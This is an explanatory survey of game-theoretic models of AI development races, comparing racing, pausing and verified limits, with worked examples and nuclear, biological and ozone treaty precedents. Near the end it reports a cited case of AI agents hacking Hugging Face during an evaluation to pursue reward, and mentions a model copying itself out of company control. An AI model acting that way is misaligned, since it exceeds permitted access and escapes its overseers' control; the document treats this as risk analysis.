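Each of these percentages is a limit on the risk the planner will accept, and the estimate of the actual risk has to come from elsewhere. If the limit is 5% and the best estimate is 20%, the planner does not build the technology, and the risk from AI is zero. If the best estimate is 3%, the planner goes ahead and the risk is 3%. Under a planner, a more dangerous technology can therefore lead to lower risk. In Jones's first model with logarithmic utility, raising the yearly danger from 1% to 2% cuts the total risk from 33% to zero.

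Some risk can therefore remain even with perfect coordination, and a planner who cares little about losing the future could choose a very dangerous path. Growiec and Prettner suspect that a few political leaders and chief executives who are unusually willing to gamble will make the actual decision. They suggest roughly representing such people with a risk aversion of 1 or below. They also point out that competition might force leaders to take the gamble.

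### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI, with nobody in charge. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The paper gives no death toll for the disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

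Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams are in the same position, so look for an equilibrium in which they choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, t. It overtakes its best rival if that rival was ahead by less than t, which adds t/μ to its chance of winning. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or s × e. The expected gain is therefore

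t × s × e / μ

The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is t/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = μ / (n × e)

Since s cannot exceed 1, s = min(1, μ/(n × e)). The probability of disaster is 1 − s, which agrees with the formula in the paper. With μ = 1 and e = 1, this probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity lowers it to zero for two teams but only to 60% for five.

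The number of teams matters because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less reason to protect its own success than a team with an even chance. Capability also matters, because when μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and skimping on safety gains little. Raising μ from 1 to 2 removes the risk for two teams even at full enmity.

In this model, the only downside of safety is that it sets a team back in the race. A planner who controlled all the teams would choose s = 1, so competition causes all of the risk. Jones's planner, by contrast, accepts some risk even with no competitors, because caution means giving up growth.

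### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

When each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams cut safety the most, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team's capability is public, the result depends on the leader's lead over the second team, d. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level d below the leader's s, so winning would be worth s − d. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stops trying to overtake when these values are equal, at s = d/e. The leader can therefore choose a high safety level without being overtaken only when it is well ahead.

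With μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams take fewer risks when they do not know where they stand, because any of them may already be winning and could spoil its own success by cutting safety. A team that knows it is behind does not have this worry, and its willingness to take risks forces the leader to take some too.

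Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk to zero only if neither knows its own capabilities. If both do, the same change lowers the risk from 67% to 56%. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that teams were effectively ignorant of their capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would succeed. That is harder to believe now that companies can compare their models on public benchmarks, so the smaller reduction may be more relevant to policy.

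Private knowledge can also reverse the effect of extra competitors, so that they lower the risk. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

These results do not show that secrecy is a good policy. The information at issue in the model is about capability, and every team already knows exactly how risky a given safety level is. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can damage the trust rivals need to reach an agreement. The teams in their model also choose only once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time. It describes a strategy in which tied firms both pause, provided they are not too far beyond a safety threshold.

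### When a shared loss drops out of the decision

In the Armstrong model, making disaster worse makes teams more careful. Suppose a disaster is worth −1 instead of 0 and everything else stays the same. At full enmity, the gap between success and disaster is now twice the gap between success and losing to a rival, which has the same effect as halving enmity. With two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

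Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In this paper, first posted in December 2025, two countries decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gets its value, V. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss of D, which stands for global ruin. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

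leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, so neither country's timing depends on how bad the catastrophe would be.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let π be 80% and I be 10.

| Value of AI above which ... | Loss of 100 each | Loss of 1,000 each |
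|---|---|---|
| leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| deployment pays for the leader | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| deployment pays for both countries together | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the suicide region. In this region, a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if the other country deploys first. A larger loss widens the region because it raises the second threshold without changing the first.

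### What the cancellation needs

The most important assumption is about what happens if a country waits. If the value is 30 and the loss is 100 for each country, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so leading is better. But if neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −6, so a country that trusted its rival to wait would wait too.

The same is true everywhere in the suicide region, because the region consists of the cases where the leader expects a loss. If both countries can hold back, they are in a trust dilemma. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given once a race has begun, which rules out the equilibrium in which both wait. He contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can sustain cooperation if the danger is large enough compared with the advantage of being first.

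Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same point. He finds that a larger loss discourages a nuclear first strike, but he assumes that a country that waits will survive. If he assumed that the enemy would strike anyway and that both countries would suffer equally, the loss would cancel there too.

The cancellation also requires the chance of disaster to be the same whichever country deploys. Suppose each country thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. With a loss of 100 each, the threshold for deploying first falls from 12.5 to zero. The loss now encourages haste, because each country believes it is protecting the world from the other's system. If each thought its rival was more careful, a larger loss would make it more willing to wait. Doubts about a rival's rationality could have a similar effect to doubts about the safety of its system.

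Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a penalty that only the leader pays if its system proves unsafe. A penalty of 2D would make the leader count both countries' losses, and in the example it raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two countries combined. Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller penalties would still help. The second is to share the prize. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the value also raises the threshold to 62.5, provided the leader keeps its promise after winning.

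He also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make countries revise D upwards. But an accident might also change their view of π. If they lowered their estimate of the chance that a system was safe from 80% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. This is still well below 62.5, but the race would slow somewhat without any new penalty or agreement.

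### How much of the speed comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares an uncontrolled race with a coordinated one in a single model. When its three AI companies race without controls, development takes 18 months and the risk of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI is 75%, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A common limit on the computing capacity each company could use for capability research would lengthen development to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. The limit maximises the companies' joint payoff and ignores losses to everyone else, so a planner who cared about the public might choose differently.

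The companies depart from the common rule because each bears only part of the harm its speed can cause, and because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Gan compares these two causes by asking how much a month's delay must lower cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Acting jointly, the companies would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, which is Gan's monthly discount rate. A company that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times that reduction, or 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower the hazard by 0.083, about eleven times what such a company needs, yet the companies still refuse it. Gan attributes this remaining gap to the prize.

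That conclusion partly reflects how Gan built the model. He assumes that racing companies put half of their computing capacity into capability research, then sets the strength of the competition for the prize so that they choose that amount. The speed of the race is therefore an input. The prize's contribution also depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, but the prize's average share over both orders is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average is 44%.

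The common rule also comes close to a pause in capability research. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a 69-month schedule leaves about 0.06% of computing capacity for that research, compared with 50% in the race. Progress continues only because total capacity doubles every six months and is almost 3,000 times larger by the end. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its capacity to safety research, up from 5%, lowers the risk much less than the common rule does, from 75% to 53.6%.

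Adding companies makes each one more reluctant to slow down, because each takes into account a smaller share of the hazard. With five companies instead of three, that effect alone would raise the required reduction from 0.0075 to 0.0125. Each company might still do less research if each new company added its own hazard, but total risk rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan summarises a related result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed.

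A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. But Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if they all published their capability research immediately, since none could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its own research added. In practice, companies release findings late and keep some private, so this condition isn't met. Shared information can be dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learn how far ahead their rivals are but cannot catch up by copying them. In Gan's case, publication removes the lead.

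## When restraint can hold without an enforcer

A modeller can work out from the rivals' interests whether they would hold back, instead of assuming perfect coordination or none. This matters most for states. No court or police force can make a superpower keep a promise, so restraint between states lasts only if it is an equilibrium.

### The race as a trust dilemma

Some Americans want their country to race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their main argument is that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that this is true, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. It then argues that anyone who accepts these assumptions should want to avoid a race.

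An ASI that could neutralise a nuclear arsenal would give China a reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. It would also threaten the United States if its developers lost control of it. Even a controllable ASI would give the few people in charge of it the power to overthrow their own government. Only a very rapid advance is likely to bring a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, but a rapid advance leaves little time to work out how to control the system.

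Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. To illustrate, they give each country 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if each pair lists the column player's payoff first.) Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then better when

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

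which means when q is above 11%. The wider the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race, the less trust a country needs. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

The 11% depends on made-up payoffs, however, and another example in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. In that example, the United States is close to building ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out the dangers of war and domestic tyranny. If these brought the total danger of building to 60%, the United States would need to be only 40% sure that China would hold back.

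Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states would need little enforcement once each had shown the other that it was rational. But two rational states can still race in a trust dilemma.

### How dangerous racing has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two people who think restraint is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any agreement to be very unstable because either side could easily break out of it. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", since a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

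The post answers Ash with a simple game. If neither side builds ASI, nothing changes. A side that builds ASI and keeps control of it gains W. With probability q it loses control, and both sides suffer a loss of D. Building alone is therefore worth

(1 − q)W − qD

and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when this is negative, at q = W/(W + D). Ash's 50% is right if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. One reader of the post objected that a leader who hoped ASI would cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would push the threshold back up.

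Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but not necessarily easy. In the post's model, the loser of the race loses W to the winner, and if both sides build, each is equally likely to win. A side then does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival will also hold back with probability at least (1 − q)W/(qD). With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, this minimum is 90% when the chance of doom is 11%, so an agreement reached just past the threshold would collapse at the first serious suspicion. It falls to 44% when the chance of doom is 20%, and to 11% when it is 50%.

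Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar threshold in a model where one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops cautiously while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Mutual caution is an equilibrium when

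c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 30%, the cost has to exceed 12. But mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium, however large the cost. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, so the other can't reduce it by holding back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat can sustain caution even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and that mutual caution leaves both countries better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration would. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment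 to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Four outcomes from one game

The games so far treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead. Each state chooses whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. If both states pause, one of them still reaches ASI eventually.

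Four quantities determine what they choose. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the cost of losing control of ASI, measured against a safe win worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

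P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. When σ is 0.1, an evenly matched state that races alone wins 82% of the time.

Now let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and will pause even while its rival races if

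C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

The table applies these formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. It shows the values of C that lead to each outcome, with the names Roussel and colleagues use.

| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the leader pauses | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
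| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A moderate lead can remove the need for trust. If the cost is 5, two evenly matched states might race or pause, depending on what they expect of each other. A leader with a 73% chance of winning would pause whatever its rival did, and the rival would then prefer to pause too. But if the lead is larger and the cost is only 3, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The laggard then wins 38% of the time and 15% of its wins end in catastrophe, so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

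Reducing the winner's advantage, W, makes restraint easier. At even odds, the cost at which pausing becomes possible falls from 1.6 to 0.8 when W is cut from 1 to 0.7. Doubling σ, which measures how much luck affects who wins, has almost the same effect, and the point at which both are sure to pause also falls, from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI at all, but in their formulas one of the two always builds it.

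### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues describe 15% as an evidence-based estimate and support it with three survey results, but they do not show how they got from those results to 15%. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. Between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. An earlier survey gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

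The figures measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. The 38% to 51.4% range is a share of respondents, while the 31% includes outcomes much milder than extinction. The 15% is close to the mean answer of 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey, but Roussel and colleagues do not cite that mean as their reason for the figure.

A more serious problem is that the model needs the risk if the winner has raced, but survey respondents estimated the overall risk. Their estimates may already allow for some restraint. If they thought a race had a 50% chance of happening and restraint carried no risk, an overall risk of 15% would imply a 30% risk from racing.

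The assumed 15% risk also determines how much speed a state gains by cutting corners. For evenly matched states, a 15% risk produces two equilibria when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. That range shrinks to between 2.9 and 5.2 with a 5% risk, and widens to between 0.5 and 22.6 with a 31% risk. If the risk of racing falls from 15% to 5% when C is 2, restraint is no longer possible and both states race. The same fall when C is 7 leads both states to pause, where previously they might have raced, because racing now gains them so little.

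Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence could also mean that people now think a catastrophe is more likely, which would change the 15% rather than C. It doesn't show how bad governments think a catastrophe would be compared with what they hope to gain by winning.

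### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh amid the calls for slower development in September 2026, studies two firms that can change speed at any moment. Speeds range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). This allows the firms to react to each other, which a model with a single choice between racing and pausing leaves out.

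A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard, which may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold still faces the hazard until the threshold catches up, so the risk is a state risk.

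Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Each company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If they pace, they advance at speed g with no risk, and their profits grow at g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at α − β but they face the hazard. Racing is better for both when the extra growth exceeds the hazard, which gives the lower cutoff:

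λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

Pacing cannot last below this cutoff. Either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, because its rival can never go faster.

Now suppose that a firm has a small lead and its rival races whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader avoids the hazard for a while but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. It loses β from the rival's progress either way, so β does not affect the choice. It keeps racing as long as λ is no higher than the upper cutoff:

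(1 − g)α

Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing at all times are both equilibria. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not.

If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

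Pacing needs no outside enforcer. Between the cutoffs, each firm can keep to the speed of safety and threaten to race forever if the other goes faster. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

### Two outcomes from the same numbers

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms may either pace or race. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. After one unit of time, the chance of disaster is zero if the firms pace and 59% if they race. This difference comes entirely from what the firms expect of each other, since the inputs are the same in both cases.

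Both firms would rather pace. With a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit and racing 0.345. But neither firm can get the higher payoff by slowing down alone. In an example with the same effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find that a small leader that waits for its rival to catch up gets only 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing.

In that example, the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above safety. After one unit of racing, the chance of disaster is 80% instead of 59%, although the effective hazard is still 0.9. The effective hazard therefore shows what the firms will want to do, but not how likely a disaster is.

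Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. The table keeps the constant hazard at 0.9 and changes only g.

| Speed of safety (g) | Cutoffs | What the firms do | Chance of disaster after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 and 1.9 | Race | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Race or pace | 59% or 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pace | 0% |

In this version of the model, faster safety research reduces the risk only by giving the firms a reason to stop racing. If the hazard grows in proportion to distance, racing may remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as full-speed development.

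Restraint also depends on where the firms start. Two firms that are level but already above the threshold would have to pause until safety catches up, bearing the hazard while earning no extra growth. With g at 0.5 and the other numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that pausing is worthwhile only if the firms are within about 0.06 units of the threshold, a distance racing firms cover in about an eighth of a unit of time. Beyond that distance, they prefer to keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

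If one firm is ahead, the equilibrium with pacing also requires it to give up its lead. The leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep to the speed of safety. A leader too far above the threshold keeps racing instead of waiting.

Fudenberg and Koh show that two very patient firms can sometimes both do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. With a hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, this requires a discount rate between 1 and 1.1. The firms would then be coordinating successfully, but they would expose everyone else to a danger that pacing would avoid.

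### What a rival can hide

The threat to race in response works only if a firm notices what its rival is doing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so outsiders see only older capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh add a monitoring lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, only deployed capabilities earn profits, create risk and become visible to the other firm.

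A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for a period L before its rival finds out. It gains a lead of L(1 − g), and keeps it even if the rival then races at full speed. Whether this is tempting enough to destroy pacing depends on the hazard:

- Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, because the firms would rather race even if they could see everything.
- Between the cutoffs, pacing holds up to a maximum lag and fails beyond it.
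- At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because a secret lead is not worth the danger.

With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula for the middle case gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time, or about seven months if a unit were a year. The maximum is only 0.09 units, or about a month, at a hazard of 0.6, and 1.5 units at 0.99. A one-month delay in disclosure could therefore break an agreement or leave it intact, depending on the hazard, which nobody has measured.

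Even at a high hazard, mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the model with a lag. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot make the world safer by slowing down alone. (Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium here, which does not check how firms would behave in positions they never reach. This is why racing survives above the upper cutoff.)

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems, follow their internal work. That would also help with the harm systems can do before their developers release them, which the model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The agents were taking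 part in an evaluation at the time, not working for customers.

### How real developers differ

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody can change the speed of safety research. Real companies can move people and computing capacity into it, as in Gan's work, or out of it. If researchers need the newest models to study how those models fail, slower capability development could reduce g. At a hazard of 0.9, with α and β as before, pacing can be sustained only if safety still advances at a tenth of racing speed or more. If researchers instead used the extra time well, g would rise and pacing would be easier to sustain.

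The model also has only two firms, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Suppose a company will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals will too. One rival that is 90% likely to hold back meets that threshold. Four such rivals, acting independently, have only a 66% chance of all holding back, just below the threshold. A state also doesn't act as a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may give short-term advantage more weight than the country's long-term interest justifies.

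The assumption that everyone knows the hazard is the hardest to defend. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast the danger grows above it. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, and current assessments are imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead. They may also disagree about the danger, since policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction.

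Disagreement about the hazard undermines restraint because the less worried firm may race whatever the other does. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4, the second will race even if it is sure that the first would pace, and both will face the true hazard. Suppose the true hazard is 0.9 but each firm has a 20% chance of estimating it below the lower cutoff. The chance that at least one firm makes this mistake is 36% with two firms and 67% with five. Private doubts about a rival's rationality can also break restraint. *Racing to Ruin*, a separate paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies these doubts.

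Some of the simplifications, however, make restraint harder to sustain. The modeled firms lose only future profits in a disaster. If company heads also cared about the public or their own lives, pacing would be easier to sustain than the cutoffs indicate.

### What an average hides

In all these models, an assumption can act like a switch, which a single average conceals.

A forecaster who accepts the numbers above, with g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9, and thinks pacing and racing are equally likely would report a 30% chance of disaster after one unit of time. But the chance is zero under pacing and 59% under racing. Readers also couldn't tell from her figure what would change it. Reducing the hazard to 0.8 would lower it only to 28%, while raising the chance of pacing from 50% to 90% would lower it to 6%.

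Averaging the inputs before running the model causes a different error. Suppose she considers hazards of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 equally likely, and expects the firms to race whenever racing is an equilibrium. The chances of disaster are then 33%, 59% and zero, which average 31%. If she puts the average hazard of 0.8 into the model instead, she gets 55%. If she expects the firms to pace whenever they can, the correct average is 11%, but using the average hazard gives zero.

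She would tell her readers more by reporting the cutoffs between the equilibria, the risk in each equilibrium, and the probability she gives to each, which the models cannot supply.

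## How likely coordination is, judged by the record

Forecasters have to estimate the probability of coordination from evidence outside the models, namely how earlier attempts to restrain dangerous technologies turned out and what AI companies and governments have done so far. They must first decide what counts as coordination. By a loose definition, the United States and China already cooperate on AI, but that cooperation is nothing like the pause in Gan's models.

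### Four degrees of coordination

The weakest degree is dialogue, in which rivals meet and discuss the danger. In information sharing, they also tell each other things they would normally keep private, such as accidents and test results. In voluntary slowing, they hold back capability work although nobody could force them to. Under verified limits, each side can check that the other is keeping to its caps.

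Rivals need not go through these degrees in order. A company might slow down on its own after an accident, but that is coordination only if its rivals adjust too.

The models' low-risk branches depend on different degrees of coordination. The two-country pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* includes monitoring, so it needs verified limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing requires only that firms slow down voluntarily and have enough information to notice soon when a rival speeds up. The Delphi panel's "pragmatic mitigations" could happen without any coordination between rivals.

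Some invented numbers show what happens if a forecaster mixes the degrees up.

| Highest degree reached | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue or nothing | 50% | 30% | 15 points |
| Shared information | 25% | 28% | 7 points |
| Voluntary slowing | 15% | 20% | 3 points |
| Verified limits | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |

The total is 25.5%. A second forecaster might notice that talks are under way, put the chance of "coordination" at 90%, and give it the 5% risk that belongs to verified limits. Her total would be 7.5%.

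### Four earlier attempts

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have owned or inspected every dangerous atomic activity in the world, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

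The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Iraq ran a secret programme while under inspection, North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Even so, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But the treaty worked best on countries that were not leading the arms race. It set no cap on the arsenals of the two superpowers, and the world's stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986.

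The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

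The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much better. It committed countries to cutting production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they published evidence that somebody was making a banned chemical, CFC-11. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly.

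Each of these agreements restricted only what other parties could check. Compliance was also easier for chemical companies, which could sell substitutes for CFCs, than for the superpowers, which had no substitute for nuclear weapons.

### Choosing the comparison class

A simple way to turn a short list of cases into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n cases, the estimated chance of success in the next case is

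(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which stops a small sample from giving 0% or 100%. The last column below puts the result into the earlier two-branch formula, with a 5% risk under coordination and 30% without it.

| What counts as success | Record | Chance next time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries sign an agreement | 3 of 4 | 67% | 13% |
| They sign and mostly comply | 2 of 4 | 50% | 17.5% |
| Verified limits bind the leading rivals | 1 of 4 | 33% | 22% |
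| The same, counting only weapons | 0 of 3 | 20% | 25% |

The total risk nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, although the four cases are the same in every row. If the low-risk branch requires verified limits, only the last two rows apply, because a signature alone does not lower the risk to 5%.

Adding a single case can change the estimate. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Counting it as a success raises the bottom row to one in four, and the estimate from 20% to 33%. The cases are also not a random sample. People are more likely to remember agreements that mattered than proposals that never became agreements, so all of these percentages are probably too high.

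The chance of an agreement depends on how much time there is to reach one. The superpowers first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, 26 years after the Baruch Plan. One agreement in 26 years is a rate of about 4% a year, which gives a 32% chance within ten years but only about 6% within the 18 months that full-speed development takes in Gan's models. A forecaster who expects powerful AI soon should therefore give verified limits a much lower probability than one who expects it in the 2040s, even if both rely on the same history.

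### Where AI differs

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares AI with nuclear safety, pandemics and cybersecurity, where institutions have agreed in advance how to respond to an emergency. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents. AI harms are harder to classify. For example, nobody has agreed how serious it would be if a model copied itself out of a company's control but failed to improve itself. Mengesha adds that the older institutions learned over decades of practice, often after a disaster had pushed governments to act. With AI there may be less time, and the first disaster may be too large to learn from.

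Uncertainty about the danger makes coordination harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. When the players do not know how much is enough, investment collapses, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes.

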